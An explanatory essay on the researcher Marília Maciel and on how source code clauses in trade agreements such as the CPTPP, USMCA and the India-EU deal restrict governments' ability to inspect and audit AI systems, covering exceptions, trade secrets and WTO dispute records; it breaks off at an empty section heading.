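# Marília Maciel on trade agreements, source code clauses and the room left for AI regulation

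## Who Marília Maciel is and how trade rules reach software

Many recent trade agreements contain a source code clause, which bars governments from requiring access to the source code of software owned by a person from another member country. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which is translated into a form a computer can run. The clauses protect software firms from having to give that text to a foreign government to enter its market. They also apply to artificial intelligence, since AI products are software, and regulators increasingly want to inspect them.

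In February 2026, India and the European Union released the text of a trade agreement with such a clause in its chapter on digital trade. Suppose a European firm sells Indian banks a system that scores loan applicants, and an Indian regulator wants to check the code for unlawful discrimination before the banks start using it. Kushe (2026), in *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, argues that the regulator may have no power to ask for the code. The clause bars India from requiring source code as a condition for the import, sale or use of software. It allows exceptions for investigations, inspections and court proceedings, but Kushe thinks these apply only once a case is under way, though another lawyer might read "inspections" more broadly.

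The EU's AI Act lets authorities see the source code of a "high-risk" AI system (the category that carries the Act's strictest duties) if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions, according to *Article 74*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. They must need the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and they must have already tried tests and audits based on the firm's data and documents, without success.

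Marília Maciel is a Brazilian researcher who studies how trade treaties limit what governments can do about digital technology. According to *Marília Maciel*, a profile on Digital Watch, which her present employer runs, she received a law degree from the Federal University of Pernambuco in 2005 and had a research grant to study the taxation of electronic commerce. She later worked as a researcher and coordinator at the Center for Technology and Society of the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, and represented it at the copyright committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization.

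She then moved to DiploFoundation, usually called Diplo, a non-profit that trains diplomats and researches digital policy. *Digital economy at a crossroads* (Von der Weid, Görgen and Maciel), an article she wrote with two Brazilian officials shortly before a trade conference in March 2026, gives her title as Director of Digital Trade and Economic Security. *Navegando la brecha digital* (Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel, 2026) gives it as Director of Digital Trade and Internet Policy. The first title is probably the current one, because the second article was submitted in January, although it came out in July 2026.

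Her doctorate, from Bordeaux Montaigne University, dealt with "securitisation", the process by which governments come to treat something as a security matter. She studied how this happened to information technology in relations between the United States and China. That rivalry is directly relevant to source code, because one of the US government's main complaints was that China forced foreign firms to hand over their technology.

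She has also worked for the people who negotiate these rules. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists her as lead researcher on e-commerce under the Trade and Investment Advocacy Fund, a British government scheme that advises developing countries in trade talks. Her longest treatment of source code, *Addressing the Digital Divide in the Joint Statement Initiative on E-Commerce* (Guglya and Maciel, 2020), came out of that scheme and, like much of her work on the subject, was co-written. Delegates from developing countries had asked at a seminar in January 2020 for help with the technical issues in the talks, including source code, so the paper is more a guide than a polemic.

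### Source code, object code and algorithms

Guglya and Maciel begin with the first exercise most programming students do, making a computer display the words "Hello world". The student types a few lines into a text file in a language such as C++ or Python. People can read these lines, but the computer cannot run them until another program translates them, which can happen in two places.

With an interpreter, the translation happens on the user's computer. JavaScript, the language used in most web pages, works this way. The browser receives the programmer's code and interprets it, so visitors can read the code too, though firms often scramble it first. With a compiler, the vendor translates the program before shipping it. The customer receives "object code", a version meant for machines rather than people. To turn it back into something a programmer can work with, the customer has to decompile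 it, which Guglya and Maciel describe as extremely lengthy and expensive. Even to fix a trivial bug, the customer needs the vendor to change the source code, compile it again and deliver a new copy. Shipping only object code also helps the vendor keep the source code confidential.

A regulator that buys a compiled program can run it and test it, like any other customer, but cannot read its source code. With many AI services, the regulator doesn't even get a copy of the program, which stays on the firm's servers while users send in questions and receive answers. To see the source code, the regulator needs someone to hand it over, and a source code clause determines whether the government may require that.

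Guglya and Maciel note that people often use "algorithm" interchangeably with "code", and they try to separate the two. They define an algorithm as a well-designed series of steps for solving a hard problem, but also as "a piece of code" that is more rigorous than ordinary code. Computer scientists usually use "algorithm" for the procedure itself and treat code as one way to express it so that a computer can run it. For example, a bank might have a simple loan rule, which is to add up the applicant's income, subtract the debts, and refuse the loan if the result falls below a threshold. If one programmer wrote this rule in Python and another wrote it in C++, their source code would look quite different, but the algorithm would be the same. The bank could also write it on paper in plain English.

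If an algorithm is a superior kind of code, a treaty that protects source code also protects algorithms. But if it is a procedure, a government bound by a clause that mentions only source code could still, on a plain reading, ask a firm to explain the procedure in words. Some negotiators evidently saw the difference, since the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) refers to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", which makes little sense if the two are the same thing.

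Machine learning models also have weights, the numbers they acquire in training, which neither word quite covers. The source code contains instructions for training and running a model, but much of the model's behaviour depends on its weights. Regulators have begun to name the two separately. Draft EU procedures from March 2026 would let the European Commission inspect both the source code and the weights of general-purpose AI models, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

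### Why firms keep code secret

Software firms can use several kinds of legal protection, and Guglya and Maciel explain why most end up relying on secrecy. Copyright automatically protects source code as a "literary work" from the first line, but it covers only the text, so a rival who writes new code for the same idea doesn't infringe the copyright. A patent can protect the idea itself if the software is original enough, but the firm must file and pay for an application and disclose the invention to a government office, and the protection expires after a fixed term.

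A trade secret is confidential business information that gives a firm an edge over its competitors. The law protects it immediately, without registration, for as long as the firm keeps it secret. This suits firms that already release their code only in compiled form, but they can lose the protection suddenly. If the secret becomes public, the firm may be able to sue whoever leaked it, but it can't make the information secret again. This partly explains why firms dislike showing code to officials, even those who promise to keep it confidential.

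Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets the international minimum standard for this protection. It covers information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The holder must be able to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples.

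So Article 39 deals with dishonest conduct and does not give anyone ownership of an idea. A competitor who invents the same thing independently has done nothing wrong. The same generally holds for reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to find out how it works. Guglya and Maciel point out that Article 39 does not mention reverse engineering, and that some countries have since restricted it, for instance by allowing decompilation only as far as needed to make two programs work together. Trade lawyers call such rules, which go beyond the WTO minimum, "TRIPS-plus".

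Article 39 does not stop a government from asking for secrets either. Under its third paragraph, a state that demands unpublished test data before it approves a new medicine or farm chemical must protect the data against unfair commercial use, but does not have to stop demanding it. Guglya and Maciel conclude that TRIPS would likewise not block official requests for source code, provided that the country offers adequate remedies when someone misuses the code. The source code clauses in newer treaties therefore add to the law, since they restrict the request itself.

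### Where the rules come from and who enforces them

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is where more than 160 members agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. TRIPS is one of its agreements, and others cover goods and services. New rules for the whole membership need consensus, which has become very hard to reach, so governments have looked for other ways to make trade rules.

A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty in which two or more countries give each other terms that go beyond their WTO commitments. Modern FTAs cover far more than tariffs, and source code clauses usually appear in the chapter on e-commerce or digital trade. The Joint Statement Initiative (JSI) is a negotiation in which a subset of WTO members set out to write e-commerce rules among themselves. It grew out of a 2017 statement, and 91 members took part, by the count of von der Weid and colleagues. The text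 it produced in July 2024 has no source code clause, so for now these clauses bind countries through FTAs.

A treaty of this kind does not normally strike down a national law, so if India passed an AI law that broke a trade commitment, Indian courts and officials could go on applying it. The other party's government could start a dispute by asking for consultations. If these fail, it can usually take the matter to a panel of arbitrators, who decide whether the law is compatible with the treaty. A government that loses is expected to change the law or offer compensation. If it does neither, the winner may withdraw trade benefits, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. WTO disputes follow the same general pattern, but in December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases, which let a losing government stall a ruling by appealing.

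A software firm that objects to an audit therefore cannot enforce the digital trade chapter by itself. It has to persuade its government to take up the case, and the government may have other priorities. A country defending its law will usually rely on an exception, which permits an otherwise forbidden measure if it meets stated conditions. That defence can be weak. Writing about restrictions on data flows under the WTO's services agreement, Guglya and Maciel observe that panels and the appeals body have often found such conditions unmet. A large economy may also act without waiting for a panel. Guglya and Maciel note that in its trade war with China, the United States used its own Trade Act to put extra tariffs on more than half of Chinese imports. A small exporting country can hardly ignore that possibility when it drafts a law.

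### Policy space

Trade specialists use the term "policy space" for the freedom a government still has to choose its own laws and policies under its treaty commitments. Every treaty reduces that freedom, and governments accept this in exchange for something they want, such as access to a market. Critics complain that digital trade rules reach unusually far into domestic affairs. Morosini and colleagues cite the New Zealand law professor Jane Kelsey, who says such rules can limit what central and even local governments do inside their own borders.

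Maciel (2025) places this in a longer history in *Contemporary Trends in Digital (Trade) Governance and Rulemaking*, a set of slides from July 2025. In her account, the commercial internet of the 1990s created a tension between legal systems, which stop at national borders, and capital and technology, which cross them. Governments "solved" the tension (the quotation marks are hers) by removing barriers. She names three building blocks of the interdependence that followed. The technical one was the common internet protocol, which became mandatory in 1983. The diplomatic one was the United Nations meetings on internet governance in the 2000s. The third was trade liberalisation, at the WTO in the 1990s and later through FTAs.

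She credits this order with a global internet, consumer choice and access to markets. "The flipside", she says, was that governments had less room to make policy, at a time when "digital sovereignty" was a taboo expression. In her account, the same rules produced both effects. A country that promises not to put up barriers to foreign software gives its firms and consumers a wider market, but it also gives up some ways of controlling what comes in.

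The United States wrote most of the early templates. Maciel traces them to the mandate that American negotiators received in 2002 to remove and prevent trade barriers, and to strong lobbying by the technology and entertainment industries. When President Trump pulled out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), the eleven remaining countries went ahead with a successor, the CPTPP, in force since 2018. Morosini and colleagues note that these countries kept the TPP's e-commerce clauses largely unchanged, although American technology companies had been their chief advocates. One of these clauses covers source code, and in her slides Maciel links it to trade secrets, saying that a government's request for code could lead to a trade secret violation.

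The same slides report that trade among CPTPP members grew by 5.5% between 2018 and 2021, and by 13.2% between members that had no earlier FTA with each other. Those figures suggest that the agreement as a whole may have been worthwhile. But they cover all trade, so they can't be used to work out how much, if anything, the source code clause contributed.

Morosini and colleagues argue that a country needs the most policy space in areas where it does not yet know what it wants to do, because it lacks the facts or the capacity to act, or has not decided. This seems the more useful point for AI, since a government that has not yet worked out how to audit an AI system cannot check a draft treaty against its own audit rules to see which would have to go. Maciel (2026), in *Shaping the Global Data Economy*, accordingly adds capacity as a third thing to balance with openness and policy space, and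 suggests tying developing countries' binding commitments more closely to practical help in carrying them out.

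## What a source code clause forbids and what it allows

At a WTO forum in October 2019, according to Digital Watch's *Trade norms on access to the source code* (2019), Maciel pointed out that many services, including AI sold as a service, now depend on source code, and that several trade agreements stop governments from asking for it. Her 2020 paper with Leonila Guglya explains why governments might ask for source code and how the treaties deal with such requests.

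### Why governments ask for source code

Guglya and Maciel give nine reasons. In three of them, the government wants to use the technology or let others use it. A developing country may want foreign firms to share their technology so that local companies learn to build it, which trade lawyers call technology transfer. It may need a technology to deal with a crisis, such as climate change. Or it may have bought expensive custom-made software that the vendor can't or won't update and that officials can't change themselves.

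In the other six, the government wants to check something. It may want to audit an algorithm for unlawful bias. Tax authorities look for evasion in the software that firms use for tax planning and returns, and financial regulators check high-speed trading programs for market abuse. A safety regulator may want to read the code in a pacemaker or a self-driving car before approving it. A competition authority may suspect that Amazon ranks its own goods above those of independent sellers on its site. A court may need the code to decide whether a software producer is responsible for a flaw. Guglya and Maciel say that governments have already written such requests into national law in the last five areas, but they don't cite the laws, and they don't say the same about bias audits.

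An official who checks a program only has to read the code, while a local company that wants to build on it needs a copy and permission to use it. The trade dispute was mainly about such companies. In 2018 the trade ministers of the United States, the EU and Japan jointly condemned forced technology transfer as harmful to innovation. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, says this concern is the stated reason for source code clauses. But her paper *Algorithms Off-limits* (2022) also points out that the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States still put the clause in their agreements with one another, though nobody accuses them of forcing technology transfer. She thinks they see the clause as a "gold standard" that will strengthen their position in later talks with other countries.

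TRIPS leaves governments free to make requests for all nine purposes. Guglya and Maciel write that clauses in FTAs "could severely constrain" them, though how severely depends on the wording.

### Article 14.17 of the CPTPP

The best-known clause is Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, available in the Belt and Road Portal's *Electronic Commerce*, a copy of the treaty's e-commerce chapter on a Chinese government website. The article's first paragraph bars a government from demanding "the transfer of, or access to, source code" of software owned by a person or company from another member country "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of that software in its territory. The same applies to products that contain the software, such as cars.

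The clause binds only governments, so a bank in Peru can still refuse to buy a program unless the vendor shows it the code. *Report of the Track 1.5 Process to Review and Update the CPTPP* (Ciuriak, 2025) lists twelve CPTPP members, the original eleven plus the United Kingdom. Each may still demand code from its own firms and from firms in non-member countries. The United States is not a member, so an American company can't rely on the clause, unless perhaps a subsidiary in a member country such as Singapore owns the software.

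The treaty chapter defines neither "transfer" nor "access". In ordinary language, a firm transfers code when it hands over a copy, and gives access when it lets an inspector read the code on a computer in the firm's office. The clause forbids governments to require either, so a regulator can't avoid the ban by promising only to read the code. The ban is clearly broader than it would need to be just to stop governments from passing foreign technology to local firms.

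The chapter doesn't define "source code" either, and Irion found no definition in any of the agreements she compared. A panel would therefore have to start from the term's ordinary meaning. On her reading, this covers an algorithm written in a programming language, but not the more conceptual version that comes before it.

The words "as a condition for" tie the ban to market access. A law that keeps a program off the market until a ministry has the source code plainly breaches the clause. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a regulator orders a firm to hand over the code of a product already on sale, or when customers use a program that runs on a server abroad.

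The second paragraph limits the clause to "mass-market software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The chapter defines neither term. Mass-market software presumably includes an off-the-shelf accounting program but not a system that a contractor writes for one bank. Many AI products fall in between, because the vendor sells the same system to hundreds of customers and adjusts it for each. Guglya and Maciel note that critical infrastructure has no agreed definition and that its meaning largely depends on national law. Governments therefore have some freedom to decide what the exclusion covers, although another member could object if a government stretched it to include, say, online shopping.

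The third paragraph clarifies that companies may agree in a commercial contract to supply source code, and that a government may require a firm to modify its code to comply with the law. Irion points out that the power to demand changes does not include access to the code. A regulator could order a lender to remove a discriminatory rule from its software, but could not use this paragraph to read the code to find the rule or confirm that the lender had removed it. The fourth paragraph protects patent law, including court orders in patent disputes, as long as there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

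The start of the chapter sets other limits. The chapter doesn't apply to government procurement (what the state buys for itself), and the source code clause is subject to the "non-conforming measures" in some other chapters, which are laws and policies that a country lists in an annex to shield them from certain treaty rules. The *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects that this method protects what a government thought to list but gives up the right to regulate later, even in sectors that don't exist yet. That is a little too strong, since a country can reserve room for future measures in a sector it names. But it must do so before signing, and few governments were thinking about AI audits when they negotiated the TPP.

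Article 14.17 has no general exception for regulators, although the rules on data flows and server location in the same chapter both let a government depart from them for "a legitimate public policy objective", under certain conditions. If a government wants source code for a safety check or a discrimination inquiry and none of the narrow carve-outs applies, it has to rely on exceptions elsewhere in the treaty. Governments have often found such exceptions hard to use in trade disputes.

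Canada's official explanation of the treaty, Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2020), describes the clause in much the same way. It also states that the e-commerce chapter required no changes to Canadian law. The clause therefore apparently left Canada's existing laws intact when it joined, and any restrictions would affect only future legislation.

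### Stricter than the WTO's rules

Guglya and Maciel call clauses like this one "TRIMS-plus" as well as "TRIPS-plus". TRIMS is the WTO agreement on investment measures, which forbids governments from imposing certain conditions on investors, such as requiring a factory to buy local parts or to import only as much as it exports. It does not forbid technology transfer requirements, so under TRIMS a country can still require a foreign carmaker to share its technology with a local partner as a condition of building a factory.

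The more of that technology is software, the less useful this freedom is to a government that can't ask for source code. Guglya and Maciel say only that such a ban "could, in practice, hinder technology transfer". The text of Article 14.17 covers conditions for selling or using software, not conditions for investing. A government might therefore argue that a term in a factory licence falls outside it, though the CPTPP's investment chapter has its own restrictions on technology transfer.

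### Exceptions, and the doubt about open-source software

Some agreements have a broad exception for legitimate public policy objectives, provided that the government doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use the policy as disguised protectionism. Guglya and Maciel see this exception as an attempt to cover situations negotiators could not foresee. Some agreements have specific exceptions, either instead of the broad one or in addition to it. The most common cover critical infrastructure, military procurement, patent applications, safety and security requirements, and remedies for breaches of competition law.

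A specific exception is easier to apply, but it only helps the authority it was written for. The exception for competition law would help an authority investigating Amazon's rankings, but not a tax office or an equality body. Negotiators are still changing the lists of exceptions. *Source code provisions and evolving exceptions in economic agreements* (Hsu, 2025) traces how they have developed while regulators work out what to do about generative AI.

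Guglya and Maciel report that analysts worry a ban on requiring source code could also stop governments from asking for open-source software in their tenders. The owners of such software publish its source code under a licence that lets anyone study, change and distribute it. Governments often prefer it because it saves licence fees, frees them from dependence on one vendor and lets local programmers learn from the code. Some countries require it for voting machines, and the American military has favoured it in some purchases since 2002. The exception for "commercially negotiated contracts" might not cover these tenders, because it is unclear whether courts would count an open-source licence as such a contract.

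For the CPTPP, this worry seems mostly unfounded. The chapter excludes government procurement, so a ministry can ask for open-source software for its own offices. The Software Freedom Law Center, which advises free-software projects, also rejected the worry when the TPP text came out, in *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015). The worry is more serious where a treaty lacks the exclusion, or where a government wants to make private hospitals or banks use open-source programs, since that isn't procurement. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts the similar exclusion in the USMCA among that agreement's flaws.

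### The proposals in the WTO talks

When Guglya and Maciel wrote their paper, several participants in the JSI had proposed source code clauses, none of which are in the July 2024 text. All the proposals had a general ban, but some covered only source code while others also covered algorithms. Most forbade governments to require code as a condition for import, distribution, sale or use, as the CPTPP does. Others banned such requirements whether or not they were tied to these conditions, so a regulator could not defend an order by arguing that it had nothing to do with market access. Some proposals also covered products containing the software. Guglya and Maciel think this could affect technology transfer, presumably because so much software enters a country inside machines.

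The proposed exceptions varied even more from member to member. They included exceptions for critical infrastructure, certification procedures, voluntary contracts, public procurement, intellectual property and essential security, but no single proposal covered all of these.

Only developed countries had proposed text on source code in the talks. Guglya and Maciel suggest that, as a result, matters important to developing countries, such as technology transfer, may not have received full attention. By 2022, according to Irion, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Ukraine and the United States supported the clause, while China and some developing countries opposed it.

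The least-developed countries do not yet have to apply TRIPS in full. Their transition period was due to end in July 2021, but WTO members have since extended it to 2034. If these countries accepted a source code clause in the JSI, they would take on a rule stricter than TRIPS before they had to comply fully with TRIPS itself. Guglya and Maciel therefore thought that these countries could justifiably negotiate their own exceptions.

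### The USMCA's exception for regulators

The USMCA has both a wider ban and a wider exception than the CPTPP. Its Article 19.16, which is in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), covers algorithms as well as source code. The chapter defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Unlike the CPTPP clause, Article 19.16 has no carve-out for critical infrastructure and is not limited to mass-market software, so it also protects a program written for a single customer.

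However, its second paragraph lets a regulatory body or a court require a firm to "preserve and make available" source code or an algorithm for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". There must be safeguards against unauthorised disclosure, and a footnote adds that disclosure to the regulator or court should not harm the code's status as a trade secret, one of the main reasons firms resist. The paragraph doesn't limit the purpose of the request, so a tax inspector can use it as well as a competition authority. Guglya and Maciel call it a "blanket exception".

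Critics doubt that it is enough. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* (CUSMA is the Canadian name for the agreement) argues that the clause could still hold back AI regulation and weaken "right to repair" laws, which help owners fix the products they buy. The main difficulty is probably the word "specific", because a regulator can get the code for a particular case, but legislators may not be able to require routine disclosure by a whole industry.

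Canada and Mexico belong to both the CPTPP and the USMCA. A Mexican regulator investigating a widely sold program can point to an express exception if the program's owner is American, but not if the owner is Japanese. If the program was custom-made, a Japanese owner probably has no protection under the CPTPP, while an American owner is still protected under the USMCA. Guglya and Maciel warn that such a "patchwork" makes the law more complex and less certain.

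### An illustration: a program that ranks job applicants

This example is invented and does not come from Maciel's work. Suppose that Mexican employers use foreign programs to read CVs and rank applicants. The labour authority suspects that some of the programs rank women lower, and it considers two measures. The first would require every vendor to hand over its source code before selling such a program in Mexico. The second would require a single vendor to hand over its code after an applicant has complained.

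If the vendor comes from a country whose only relevant agreement with Mexico is TRIPS, both measures are probably lawful. The authority would have to keep the code confidential, and the vendor would need a remedy if an official leaked it to a competitor.

If the vendor is Japanese, the CPTPP applies, and the general rule is very close to what Article 14.17 forbids, because it makes access to the code a condition for sale. Mexico's best reply might be that the program isn't mass-market software, since the vendor adapts it for each employer. The treaty doesn't define that term, so nobody can be sure whether a panel would agree. If the panel disagreed, Mexico would have to rely on a measure it had listed in an annex or on the treaty's general exceptions.

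The demand after a complaint is harder to judge under the CPTPP. Article 14.17 has no exception for investigations, but the program is already on sale, so Mexico could argue that it isn't setting a condition for anything. This argument is fairly good if a vendor that refuses only has to pay a fine, but much weaker if the authority can take the program off the market, since the vendor then has to show its code to keep selling. Japan might add that the clause expressly protects court orders in patent disputes, which suggests that it doesn't protect other orders. Mexico could answer that the patent paragraph is only there to avoid doubt.

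If the vendor is American, the USMCA applies and the demand after a complaint is almost certainly lawful, because it is part of a specific investigation and the labour authority appears to be a regulatory body. The chapter doesn't define that term, though.

The general rule is doubtful under the USMCA. Mexico could argue that each check is a "specific" examination because it examines each program separately. The United States could answer that if a check on every product counts as specific, the exception cancels the ban. On a similar question, Irion argues that laws requiring conformity assessments (checks that a product meets legal standards) would be inconsistent with source code clauses. Sanchez-Graells, in *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements*, calls this "debatable", because one could read the exceptions for regulatory examination more broadly.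 The American objection seems stronger, since Mexico would be demanding code from every vendor before it had any reason to suspect a particular program.

Mexico could also require vendors to submit the program's weights, or to let officials test it on sample CVs. If the program learned its ranking from past hiring decisions, the bias may be in its weights, which neither clause mentions. Either requirement would arguably fall outside both bans. The vendor might reply that the weights are part of the software, but the treaties protect source code and, in the USMCA, algorithms expressed in it, not everything in a program.

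## Whether the clauses stop governments from auditing AI

Critics of source code clauses argue that some audits of AI systems need source code, that the clauses forbid governments from requiring it, and that the exceptions are too narrow or too uncertain to rely on. They say governments therefore end up with weaker AI laws, either because a treaty rules out stronger ones or because officials fear it might.

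Maciel has made only part of this argument. She and Guglya list bias audits among the reasons a government may want source code, and they warn that clauses in free trade agreements could severely constrain such requests. But her doubts about exceptions concern the rules on data flows. She and Guglya sound less worried about the exceptions to source code rules, and they call the USMCA's exception for regulators a "blanket" one.

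The case against the exceptions in source code clauses comes mainly from Kristina Irion's 2022 paper and an Oxford policy brief, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024). Irion is also one of the brief's eight authors, so the two works are not fully independent. Her 2022 paper draws on a study she wrote for the German federation of consumer organisations. She presented that study to members of the European Parliament and the European Commission in January 2021, according to the University of Amsterdam's *New IViR study says EU position on source code endangers AI regulation* (2021).

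Irion finds that the exceptions mostly help a court or regulator working on a particular case, usually after a product is in use. They don't cover a general law requiring independent audits of a whole class of systems. They also help only public bodies, so they wouldn't protect a law that opened code to academics, journalists or independent engineers. She advises negotiators to consult people who audit algorithms before agreeing to any new clause, and to remove overlaps with the copyright and trade secret law that already protects software.

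### What an auditor can learn without the code

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's program treats women unfairly. The simplest method is to test its outputs by submitting thousands of invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and comparing the scores. This can show discrimination, and she only needs to be able to use the program. But she learns only about the cases she thought to try, and she may not find out what causes a difference.

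She can learn from the developer's documents what the program is supposed to do, which data went into it and what the firm's own tests found, if the documents are accurate and complete. The training data may show where a bias came from, for instance if the model was trained on decisions by loan officers who turned down too many women. With the weights, she can run the model on her own computers and trace what happens inside it when it scores an applicant, but she can't read them like a rulebook because a large model has billions of them.

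How much an auditor can learn from source code depends on the kind of program. If a programmer wrote the lending rules by hand, the code contains them, and the auditor may find the line that deducts points for part-time work. If the program learned its rules from data, the code mostly shows how the developers trained the model and what the surrounding software does with its answers. The code can still matter, because that software might adjust the scores afterwards or behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during tests to cheat on emissions, and Irion notes that American academics found the responsible section of code. She thinks code review works well for targeted investigations of problems someone has already noticed, and accepts that not every audit needs it.

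Jones and colleagues put more weight on deep access. They say external auditors may need "white-box" access to a model's inner workings, such as its weights, as well as "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. They rely here on a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and others, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They add that auditors can usually only test outputs, because developers worry about trade secrets and bad publicity, and often decide how much an evaluator may see. A poor audit can do harm by persuading the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

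But the brief also says that nobody could yet determine how much disclosure an effective audit of a large general-purpose model would require. The claim that audits need source code is therefore strongest for hand-written programs and for investigations of a known fault. For large models, an auditor will often learn more from weights, training data and internal test results than from the code.

### Whether the ban covers weights and interfaces

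If weights matter more than code, a regulator bound by a source code clause may be able to ask for weights instead, since neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP mentions them. But the USMCA also protects an algorithm's steps, and a firm could argue that the weights are part of the same algorithm because the steps produce nothing useful without them.

Jones and colleagues think the scope is more open than this. Computer scientists told them that computer science has no settled definition of source code, and that people often use "code" for machine-learning models too. They conclude that a panel might reasonably read the clauses to include algorithms, training data and datasets. That reading seems hard to justify for training data, since old loan files don't instruct a computer to do anything. It is easier to justify for a trained model, which a computer runs.

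A footnote in the digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine extends the term "source code" to an algorithm embedded in the code, but not to the same algorithm in any other form, including prose. A British regulator could therefore ask a Ukrainian firm to explain its algorithm in writing. The firm's model weights would probably fall outside the ban as well, though the footnote doesn't mention them.

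Industry groups have asked for broader protection. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Google and Meta, wants to bar governments from requesting information about weights as a condition for market access, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations*. This may mean the CCIA is unsure whether the USMCA already protects weights, though lobbyists sometimes ask for a clearer version of a right they think they have. If the CCIA succeeds, regulators will lose access to the evidence that could best make up for not seeing the code.

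Irion concludes that the clauses also shield application programming interfaces (APIs) from government demands, because programmers write APIs in source code. Other programs use APIs to send requests to a system and receive its answers, and auditors use them to run tests on a large scale. If Irion is right, a clause could block even the testing of outputs.

This is the least convincing part of her case. A customer who sends a request through an API doesn't see the API's source code, and neither would an auditor. A law that made firms publish the code of their interfaces would be different. Irion expected that the EU's Digital Services Act, then a proposal, would breach the clauses by giving researchers access to platform data through APIs. The EU adopted the act later in 2022 with researchers' access included. The clauses evidently did not deter the EU in that case, though this doesn't prove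 Irion's reading wrong. Jones and colleagues recommend that future treaties state outright that APIs are not source code.

### One success in forty attempts

When a clause has no exception that fits, a government must rely on the treaty's general exceptions, which usually follow two WTO models, Article XX of the agreement on goods and Article XIV of the agreement on services. These exceptions allow measures that serve certain aims, such as protecting health or public morals. Morosini and colleagues write that governments have succeeded in only one of forty attempts to defend a measure under these articles. They cite no source in that sentence, which is part of a discussion of data flows.

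The "one of forty" figure resembles a count by Public Citizen, which campaigns against many of these trade rules. It may come from a version earlier than the group's *Only One of 44 Attempts to Use the GATT Article XX* (2015). Public Citizen's later *WTO General Exceptions* (Rangel, 2022) found two successes in 48 attempts, or one in 24, so the figure in the 2026 article is out of date, although the success rate remains very low.

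Rangel also shows where the defences failed. WTO tribunals considered the exception relevant enough to examine in 40 of the 48 cases. In nine of these, the government failed to show that its measure served one of the listed aims. In seventeen, it failed to show that the measure was "necessary" for the aim or, under some headings, related to it. In twelve, it had applied the measure in a way that discriminated unjustifiably between countries. The defence succeeded in the other two, which were disputes about shrimp and tuna, and both times the aim was to conserve natural resources. Rangel leaves out a case about asbestos in which the appeals body agreed that the measure met the exception's conditions, because that body also found no breach that needed an excuse.

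By Rangel's figures, defending governments lose about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, so the 96% loss rate in those involving the exceptions is only slightly worse. Rangel takes both figures as evidence of an unbalanced system. Another explanation is that governments mostly bring cases they expect to win and leave the most easily defended measures unchallenged. A government that loses because it applied a law unevenly can sometimes keep the law and apply it more fairly.

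Morosini and colleagues describe a case that may be a better guide to what an AI regulator would face. Brazil gave tax breaks to information technology made in the country and defended them as a way to reduce the digital divide, which it called a matter of public morals. The WTO panel accepted this broad idea of public morals but held that Brazil had not shown the tax breaks were necessary. A panel would probably also accept preventing discrimination as a legitimate aim. It might then ask why the regulator couldn't test the program's outputs or read the firm's documents instead of demanding the code. Such a demand will be harder to justify as these other methods improve.

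Irion adds that the government has to prove its case, and that the outcome is less predictable because countries don't yet agree on how to govern algorithms. She thinks a law aimed only at high-risk systems has a better chance than one that covers all software.

### Exceptions inside the clauses

The USMCA's source code clause has its own exception for specific investigations. A regulator relying on it doesn't have to show that its request for code is necessary or pass the WTO's test on discrimination. It only has to stay within the exception's terms and protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. The WTO's record is therefore a poor guide to how often such a defence would succeed. It is much more relevant to the CPTPP, whose clause has no exception for investigations.

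The exceptions have also become broader. Jones and colleagues criticise the USMCA for allowing access only case by case, but they describe the UK-Ukraine agreement as significant progress. Its exception drops the word "specific" and covers a "designated conformity assessment body" as well as regulators and courts. A government could therefore require checks before a product goes on sale, which Irion thought the older clauses prevented. The UK-Singapore agreement also exempts measures to monitor compliance with codes of conduct and standards.

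The brief still finds gaps in the Ukrainian text. It doesn't define "designated conformity assessment body", so it's unclear whether a private auditing firm would count, although Britain hopes to rely on such firms. The exception doesn't help trade unions and consumer groups that want to examine a system before an employer or a shop introduces it, or people who settle a dispute with a platform through mediation instead of going to court. The text also doesn't preserve the exceptions in British copyright and trade secret law. Most of these gaps affect private parties, and a regulator with a reason to inspect a product would have little trouble under this wording.

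Progress has not been uniform, however, since the 2026 agreement between India and the EU has the mostly reactive exceptions that Kushe criticises.

Jones and colleagues would prefer the British government to drop source code clauses and adapt the articles on trade secrets that many FTAs already contain. The adapted articles would forbid dishonestly accessing, using or disclosing code, and would expressly leave regulators free to do their work. If the government insists on keeping the clauses, they recommend a narrow definition of source code and an exception for any assessment carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator or court. They also suggest a general exception for technology regulation, modelled on the EU's agreement with New Zealand, which lets each side adopt whatever measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data. Such wording would make it hard for a panel to question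 a government's judgment. Software firms would probably object that a government could use it to justify almost any demand for code.

### The case for the clauses

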